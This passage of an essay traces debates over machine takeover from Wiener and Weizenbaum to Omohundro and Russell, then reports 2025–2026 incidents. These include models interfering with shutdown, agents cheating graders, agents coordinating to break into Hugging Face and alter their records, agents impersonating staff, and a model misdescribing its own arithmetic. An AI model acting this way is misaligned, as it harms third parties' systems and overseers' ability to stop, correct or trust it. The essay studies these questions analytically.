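Michie and Weizenbaum had similar worries. Michie's story of a city run by an integrated system was about the future, but Weizenbaum thought large organisations were already in that position. He quoted Wiener's warning that people might not understand a machine's behaviour in time to act on it, and wrote that this had "long since become reality".

Weizenbaum's explanation rested on how large systems are built and maintained, not on learning or any other advanced technique. Teams of programmers build a large system over many years and patch it as problems arise. By the time people rely on it, most of the team has left, and nobody understands the whole. He concluded that nobody can then say what rules the system uses to reach its decisions. He also concluded that nobody dares to change it much, because a change might make it stop working altogether, so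 such systems "can therefore only grow".

Weizenbaum's gravest example is the secret American bombing of Cambodia, during which the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of the raids into false ones. Senior officials with access to the secret reports believed the false versions. Admiral Thomas Moorer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators it was unfortunate to have become "slaves to these damned computers". Weizenbaum thought Moorer was evading responsibility, because officers had ordered the falsification. The example therefore fits the claim that people misuse computers better than the claim that they cannot understand them. The two claims connect only at the end, when a lie that some officials had put into the machine deceived others who trusted its output.

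Buchanan agreed that programs were hard to understand and that managers had given up some responsibility to them, but thought that researchers could help. He argued that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if a competent manager is willing to overrule it. He had helped develop MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and could list the rules behind its advice. He preferred Wiener's policy of giving people and computers the tasks suited to each. His remedy works much less well for today's trained networks than for programs made of readable rules.

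The prediction that large systems can only grow was too pessimistic. In the late 1990s, firms and governments feared that old programs would misread the year 2000. Although the original programmers had often retired, organisations searched and repaired the programs, and few serious failures followed. Analysts put the cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The repairs were possible because everyone knew the deadline and roughly what the fault looked like. There is no such deadline for finding a bad rule that a system applies unnoticed.

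### The computer professionals and the missile warning

The next critics were researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, who began an electronic discussion of the risk of nuclear war in 1981 and founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1983. Its first chairman was Severo Ornstein, who had helped to build the forerunner of the internet. Also in 1983, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a self-driving army vehicle, a "pilot's associate" for fighter aircraft, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

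DARPA's planners argued that battles were becoming too fast and too unpredictable for existing computers. Defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so quickly, they wrote, that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". Wiener had feared that speed would push people out of such decisions, but the planners gave the need for speed as a reason for the programme.

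Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman replied for CPSR in *Strategic Computing: An Assessment* (1985). They argued that DARPA was offering AI as a cure for unpredictability, although computers are least reliable in situations their designers did not anticipate. Such a programme could give politicians and the public a false sense of security. They concluded that nobody should use AI to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

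Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, explained in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) why better programming would not solve the problem. He began with 5 October 1960, when the new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way. The officers doubted the warning because there was no particular crisis, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon.

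Some computer scientists hoped to prevent failures with program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program is correct. Smith examined what "correct" means here:

1. A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires.
2. The specification describes the task in terms of a model of the world, which leaves out most of the world, as any usable model must.
3. At Thule, the model had no moon in it.
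4. No proof about the program can show that the model includes everything that matters, because the proof relates one description to another and the world is not a description.

A verified program might therefore have given the same warning. This also answers McCarthy, who had told Weizenbaum to criticise the wrong assumptions people put into a program, not rationality. McCarthy was right that the fault lies in the assumptions, but people can correct only the assumptions they know they have made, and the designers at Thule had left out the moon without deciding to.

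Smith's argument applies to people as well, since they also act on incomplete models. The officers resolved the 1960 alarm by using facts from outside the radar's model, such as Khrushchev's travels. A machine that knew as much as they did could in principle reason in the same way, so Smith's argument is strongest against systems with a fixed, narrow model. It also supports leaving time to check alarms. In 1979 a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced false signs of an attack. Officers dismissed both alarms after finding that the radars and satellites had detected nothing.

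CPSR soon had a larger target, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which critics called "Star Wars". The software engineer David Parnas resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust software that its makers could never test in a real attack. That October he and Weizenbaum debated two of the plan's defenders, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, at MIT. The defenders' panel later recommended many loosely connected defences instead of one vast program, since engineers could test the parts separately. That answers some of Parnas's objection, but the parts would still have to handle any unexpected tactics the attackers had devised.

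### A distraction from takeover or a road to it

These critics agreed with Samuel that people are responsible for what computers do, but they did not think that made computers harmless. In the tool view, a good user makes a tool safe, but Weizenbaum thought that tools also change their users. He wrote that the clock had taught people to eat at mealtimes rather than when they were hungry. McCarthy questioned this, joking that programmers seemed to eat more spontaneously than people did before clocks. The joke shows that Weizenbaum's historical claim was weak, but a well-meaning official who relies on a computer can also lose the habit of judging for himself, and better intentions will not restore it.

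Weizenbaum's emphasis on responsibility could easily turn people away from the question of takeover. He objected when officials spoke as if the computer had made a decision, because this let them avoid responsibility for it. To anyone alert to that excuse, "the machines took control" sounds like another one. CPSR's objections could also draw attention away from takeover, because they depended on AI being unreliable. A critic who opposes automated weapons only for that reason has no objection left if the systems become reliable, which is when commanders will be most willing to hand over decisions.

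There is no good evidence of how many people were diverted in this way. Michie's reading list suggests that at least one researcher could take both concerns seriously.

The disagreement continues in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect most risks to come from how people deploy it, and organisations to adopt it slowly in dangerous settings because of regulation and the consequences of failure. They think policies designed to stop a superintelligent machine could do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands. Like Weizenbaum, they focus on people's choices, though he would probably not have shared their confidence in institutions after watching the Pentagon.

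Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that delegation can itself end in a permanent loss of human control. States and companies have had to serve people to some extent because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs better, that need disappears, and any company or government that keeps people in charge falls behind competitors that do not. Laws and culture may then drift away from what people want. All this could happen without a machine rebelling or having aims of its own, and without any one person making a decision that looks like surrender. Weizenbaum described a similar problem on a smaller scale when he wrote about computer systems becoming indispensable.

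The argument holds only if AI outperforms people at nearly everything and voters do nothing while they still have the power to act. Neither is certain. But if competition does drive the process, Weizenbaum's remedy is too weak. He asked individual scientists to refuse work on grounds of conscience, and a laboratory or an army that refuses alone leaves the work to a rival.

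## Whether a machine needs a will to act against its makers

Weizenbaum feared that people would hand control to machines that never opposed them. Wiener and Good also feared machines that work against their makers' wishes. The two sides therefore disagreed about how machines would behave, which people could in principle observe.

Samuel held that all of a machine's intentions come from its programmer. McCarthy held that a machine would wish for freedom or power only if programmers deliberately simulated that wish. If they were right, a machine that nobody designed to resist people may break down or make mistakes, but it should not work around its operators in an organised way. If one does, an investigator should be able to find the instruction responsible. Wiener thought a machine could defeat its makers' wishes by pursuing a badly stated purpose well, and Good implied the same by treating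 the machine's docility as a condition that might not hold. If Wiener and Good were right, a machine can oppose people without being instructed to. This should happen wherever people stand between a capable machine and its goal, and more often as machines improve. McCarthy partly conceded this when he described a machine that controls the man who rewards it, but he expected people to build AI in another way.

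### Omohundro's chess robot

Neither Wiener nor Good explained why a machine would resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, argued that, without special precautions, a robot that only plays chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on.

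Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has one task and a 90 per cent chance of finishing it if it keeps running. Its operator has a 30 per cent chance of switching it off first, in which case it fails.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent.
- If it disables the switch, the lost time cuts its chance of finishing to 85 per cent, but the operator can no longer stop it.

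A robot programmed to choose the action most likely to achieve its goal will disable its off switch if doing so improves its chances. Nothing in the calculation represents fear or resentment, and the robot would use the same calculation to deal with a fallen tree in its path.

If the operator is certain to turn the robot off after a failed attempt on the switch, the attempt is worthwhile only if it works more than about 74 per cent of the time (0.63 ÷ 0.85). A clumsy robot will therefore leave the switch alone when a skilful one with the same goal would not, so good behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence about a stronger one. A designer could deduct points for touching the switch, but the robot might then distract the operator instead. The designer could also leave the robot unsure of what he wants, so that it treats his reaching for the switch as a sign that it is doing something wrong.

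Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the robot's goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, the chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a system that had become very poor, which might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals if the alternative was worse for its existing goals.

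The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means serve many ends. McCarthy could have accepted the first thesis, since he also denied that intelligence brings ambition. The second contradicts him, because it implies that a machine with no ambition may still seek power as a means to its other goals.

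### Objections to the theory

Omohundro expected audiences to agree that this was a problem and start discussing safe designs. Instead, he recalled, some people at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects to the chess example because a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space of legal moves. More computing power would therefore never lead it to guard its own power supply. Like Minsky's chess example, the theory then applies only to systems that choose among actions in the wider world. The post also raises the question of programs with a larger search space. Developers now give language models a computer, software tools and often an internet connection, so the objection applies to far fewer systems than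 it did in 2018.

Another objection is that convergence is weaker than Bostrom suggested. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more options open. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. But developers do not choose goals at random. They want systems that finish long, difficult tasks, and access, time and information usually help with those.

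Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis, arguing that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them and act on them. This argument assumes that knowing what is right makes an agent want to do it, but many intelligent people have knowingly done wrong.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the theory describes an ideal agent with one fixed goal and consistent plans. People are not like that, and trained networks may not be either. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks come close enough to this ideal for the theory to apply.

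### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Samuel chose the features that his checkers program could use and could read the weight it gave to each. Developers of language models usually begin by training a network to continue text, and then improve its work on practical tasks through reinforcement learning:

1. The system attempts a task, such as writing a program.
2. A grader, often automatic, scores the result.
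3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that whatever the system did in its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

Developers choose the tasks and the grader, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If honest work passes one time in ten and a shortcut passes one time in two, training strengthens the shortcut five times as often. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

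More capable systems find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent (a model that works through a task by itself with software tools) that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The grader gave it a positive reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. Samuel could answer that OpenAI put the behaviour in by supplying the grader. But his account also implied that engineers would find the cause among their instructions, and no instruction told the agent to do this. OpenAI found the pattern only by reviewing the records of millions of attempts.

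### Tests of shutdown and cheating

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested the prediction about off switches. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they ran the test with instructions making clear that shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when the instructions expressly forbade it. These results give little support to the idea that models value their own survival, but they show that a model can put finishing a task ahead of an order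 to stop.

The evidence about cheating is stronger. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model obtained hidden material that described the expected answer.

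The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust.

METR also warned that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The misbehaviour was open, which partly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

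A model that cheats on a test pursues the score instead of the work its makers wanted, though it is hardly rebelling. Wiener had described this gap between stated and intended purpose.

### Agents that broke into a company to learn how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that each require a model to attack software through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. It left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products to measure the models' full abilities.

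In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

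The attack began with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by the wrong method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the effort gained them nothing.

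This is close to what Wiener's side predicted. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and nobody told any of them to attack a company. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Information about the scorer and access to the company that might have it were instrumental subgoals.

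Other details do not fit the theory of the single-minded agent. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which Omohundro's chess robot would never do. One hesitated because its instructions did not cover harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating carried over from training models to work in teams.

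Wijk and colleagues studied the records of AI agents and found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small ways. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material, and admitted that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things.

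### The human share

People who share Samuel's view today can point to many human decisions behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI rewarded some cheating in training, set impossible tasks and ran the test without the monitors it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a follow-up test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a test of this kind on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop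 it.

These failures explain why the agents had the opportunity, and the rewards in training may explain why they took it. Neither shows that anybody intended the result. The company could have stopped the agents at any time, but it began to do so only on 19 July, after an alert and nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Like Wiener's operator, it had a working switch but did not know when to use it.

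The hundredfold reduction shows that better instructions and supervision make a large difference, as McCarthy expected. It also fits Omohundro's theory, because he predicted trouble only "without special precautions". It is still unknown how well the precautions would work on a more capable system.

None of this was machine takeover. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI reported only that they gained administrator access to a research cluster, with no effect on customers' data or its products. It called the episode an "outlier scenario", but also a warning shot. METR judged in June that current models' limited abilities did more than their good behaviour to keep the risk of catastrophe down. Anthropic,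 another developer, had concluded in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Developers have an interest in such conclusions, but they have also published much of the evidence against themselves.

### Other incidents of 2026

Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) describes British tests in which agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real outside systems, under permissive conditions. OpenAI reported in July that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, and had since restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

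In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, asked agents to recover the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which publishes the real problems. In three hours they sent its staff 487 messages, some of them posing as employees. Nobody had told them to break in or impersonate anyone. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms the impersonation and adds that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch did not verify, and admitted faults in its procedures. Ordering agents never to give up on an impossible task is a mistake, so the test mostly illustrates Wiener's point about obedience.

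OpenAI disclosed a stranger case on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Neither side's theory explains the scripts, because no known goal required them. Training may produce habits that nobody asked for and that serve no purpose.

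Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?* cites a British observatory's count of more than 1,600 reported real-world incidents in 2026. The count includes both ignored instructions and serious breaches, and it depends on what people choose to report, so it cannot show how often these incidents happen or whether more capable models are more prone to them.

### An observation that would settle it

The incidents refute the claim that a machine will work against its makers' wishes only if somebody programs it to. They do not show whether competent pursuit of a goal is enough, because training had rewarded some of the conduct and the tasks were often impossible. METR has asked for independent investigations that would help answer this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, their aims include finding out whether particular training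 runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

For a decisive test, researchers would need a series of increasingly capable models, and would first have to search their training records for any reward for tampering or deceit. They would give each model an ordinary task that it could finish honestly, and tell it clearly that people may stop it at any time. Partway through, an operator would announce that he was about to switch the model off, in conditions it could not distinguish from real work. If the models interfered, and did so more often as they became more capable, Wiener's side would be right that a machine can oppose people without having a will or being rewarded for opposition. If even the most capable models let the operator stop them, that would favour McCarthy, provided researchers could also examine the networks and rule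 out that the models were waiting for a better chance.

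## Whether it was safe to wait

Even if a capable machine can work against its makers without having a will, people in the 1970s may still have been right to leave the problem for later. Those who gave this advice relied on three premises:

1. There was plenty of time. Shannon thought in 1963 that people would not reach this bridge for a long while, and Lighthill ruled out speculation about anything after the year 2000.
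2. There would be warning. Samuel said people would have to look again if large trained networks became practical, and some of Fredkin's colleagues told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming.
3. Whoever could build human-level AI would understand it well enough to control it. This was McCarthy's premise.

### Russell's case for starting early

Good had argued in 1970 that it was not too early to discuss safeguards. Stuart Russell made a fuller case for early preparation in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that if astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in fifty years, people would not wait until the forty-ninth year to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take.

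Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but AI researchers do not know when human-level AI will arrive or what it will be like. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the AI industry was more like a project to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

Russell expected preparation to take a long time because he thought the field's basic method was flawed. Designers give a machine a fixed objective, and it pursues that objective however badly they stated it. He wanted machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behavior.

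Suppose a robot is considering an action that its owner is equally likely to value at +60 or at −40. (The numbers are invented.)

- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it announces its plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, she lets it go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad one. It can expect 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30.

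Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, this robot does best by leaving the switch alone. But this is true only while it is unsure of the action's value. Once it is certain that the action is worth +60, it gains nothing by letting her decide, and if she often makes mistakes, it may do better by ignoring her.

### How long there was

For decades, the sceptics were right that human-level AI was not close. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, about a third of respondents predicted it in twenty years, but nothing close to it existed in 1992. The middle answer was fifty years, and in 2022 no machine had the general intelligence of an adult.

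Later surveys asked a harder question. Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, gives these answers:

| Year of survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
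| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date has come nineteen years closer in eight years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll with a median of 2040 to 2050, so opinion has not moved steadily in one direction.

None of these dates is firm. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two questions sound nearly the same, and the people who ran the survey do not know why the answers are so far apart. In October 2026 the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent thought that AI as capable as a well-trained person already existed, and 52 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental discovery. In 1972 McCarthy had said much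 the same about the need for discoveries. At the early end, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, with a title that places the intelligence explosion in 2027.

With forecasts this uncertain, the median is a poor guide to when preparation should start. Suppose safeguards take twenty-five years to develop. If the median forecast in 1972, fifty years, had been right, work could have waited until 1997. But if the third of respondents who said twenty years had been right, it should have begun in 1967. Someone who took both forecasts seriously in 1972 had a reason to start at once, even though the early date turned out to be wrong.

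### The warnings of 2026 and the response

Russell doubted that people would see a breakthrough coming. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, who had read a report of the speech, thought of the neutron chain reaction. However, the first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later, so the few people who understood Szilard's idea did have warning of the bomb.

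AI might leave less time, because it can speed up research on AI. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Chan and colleagues argue that automating this research could compress years of progress into months. The simplest model of this feedback is a curve that doubles each time half the remaining time has passed. If the end point is sixteen years away, the curve doubles after 8, 12, 14 and 15 years, then at ever shorter intervals, so an observer halfway there has seen only one doubling.

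Curves like this are also easy to fit and easy to believe. In 1960, the year of Wiener's article, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which did not happen. Chan and colleagues likewise treat the infinite end point of their model as the point where it breaks down.

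Warnings of a sort came in 2026, before any catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

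On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei also wanted independent evaluators to help test models. One obstacle, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, is that American competition law might treat a joint slowdown by rival companies as collusion. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the companies were overstating the need to act together. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he said they could stop on their own.

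Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligent machines, and President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the race. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,064 American adults in which 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Trump's reason would apply equally to any country that thought it was ahead or could catch up, even if the danger were certain. It is therefore a reason not to slow down alone, and has little bearing on whether all countries should slow down together.

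Other critics questioned the warnings themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that a lethal virus is very hard to make even with a design. Khlaaf's objection is fair against a bare estimate of extinction risk, which no experiment can check, but researchers can test how agents behave when people try to stop them. Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt one route to extinction, but it does not apply to a takeover that people survive.

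Those who expected warning were right that signs would appear first, but they also assumed that people would recognise the signs and act on them together. The same events persuaded the heads of rival companies to endorse a slower pace, though they did not persuade a president. It is hard to say what sign short of a disaster would persuade everybody.

### Building without understanding

McCarthy's premise about understanding has held up worst. In 1973, Michie gave a reason to accept it when he wrote that there was no longer a meaningful distinction between a theory of some intelligent function and a program that carries it out. A programmer who has written down every step of a proof-finding method has something like a theory of it. If all AI were built this way, nobody could build human-level AI without learning how it worked.

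Developers can build a trained network without understanding how it works, because they write only the training procedure and nobody chooses the billions of weights it produces. Michie thought generalising from examples was the most interesting capability and the one researchers understood least. Language models can now do this to a good extent, but researchers still lack the theory he hoped for.

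The developers themselves say they do not understand these systems well. In an April 2025 essay on the urgency of understanding them, Amodei called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Developers can read every weight in a network but mostly cannot tell what the weights mean. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published that year, Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They thought their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

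One of their examples bears on McCarthy's plan to ask an intelligent machine about the consequences of using it. The model added 36 and 59 by two processes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. There was nothing to gain by misleading anyone about a sum. The model had apparently learned to do arithmetic and to explain it separately, so anyone who relied on its explanation would have been wrong about how it had added the numbers.

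Understanding may not keep improving either. In a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the analyst Michael Deng noted that OpenAI calls its newest model safer than earlier ones, but that the model may also be less transparent.

A defender of McCarthy can answer that people often control things before they have a theory of them. Engineers ran steam engines for a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. But boilers exploded one at a time, and engineers could study the wreckage and build better boilers. If a machine took control, people might not get a second attempt. By McCarthy's own reasoning, his advice to wait no longer held once developers chose to build systems that nobody understood.

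### The question put to researchers again

In the 1972 poll, about half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk negligible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the nearest modern equivalent, a question from the AI Impacts series. It asks researchers how likely they think progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

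AI Impacts put the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. It is tempting to conclude that half the field was worried in 1972 and half is worried now, but the two results are not strictly comparable:

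- "Negligible" is a word and 10 per cent is a number. Someone who thinks the risk is 3 per cent falls in the less worried half in 2024, but might have chosen "substantial" in 1972.
- Takeover could include a gentle rule by machines that leaves people comfortable, like the one at the end of *I, Robot*. The modern question covers only outcomes about as bad as extinction.
- Unlike the 1972 poll, the modern survey has a documented sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Its researchers think that staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented.

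The answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of the Harvard event put an adapted version of the question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend a talk on extinction are not typical, and people who answer surveys about it may also be atypical, to a lesser degree.

The modern answers also help to explain why a common worry can get little attention. Researchers can think takeover is a real possibility and, like Weizenbaum, worry more about what people will do with computers. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. When another study asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named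 a threat to humanity's existence.

The worry has not produced agreement about how fast AI should develop. In a 2024 survey, 34 per cent of respondents said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. In the Cybernews survey two years later, nearly 40 per cent wanted development to slow. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently in the same survey.

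### Whether early work could have helped

All this shows that waiting was risky, but not that starting in 1970 would have helped. McCarthy's best point was that people cannot write good rules for a machine they cannot yet imagine. A historian could settle the matter by checking whether the inventors of each safeguard that developers now use or propose needed modern networks, or only needed to take the question of machine takeover seriously.

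Anyone in the association Good proposed could have worked out the result about the robot that leaves its off switch alone, if they had asked the question. The arithmetic uses expected values, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set out for decisions of this kind in the 1940s, and Good was an expert on them. But applying the result to a trained network would have required a further method, because developers do not write the network's goals and so cannot simply type in the uncertainty that makes the robot safe. By contrast, nobody could have developed a way to monitor an agent's written reasoning before there were programs that reasoned in writing.

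Researchers can also test whether preparation carries over from weak machines to strong ones. One team would devise safeguards using only a small network from several years ago, and another would apply them unchanged to a current model. If the safeguards worked, people could have begun preparing at least as soon as they had small networks to practise on, which was well before 1990. If the safeguards failed, the work Good's association did in its first twenty years would probably not have carried over to stronger machines.
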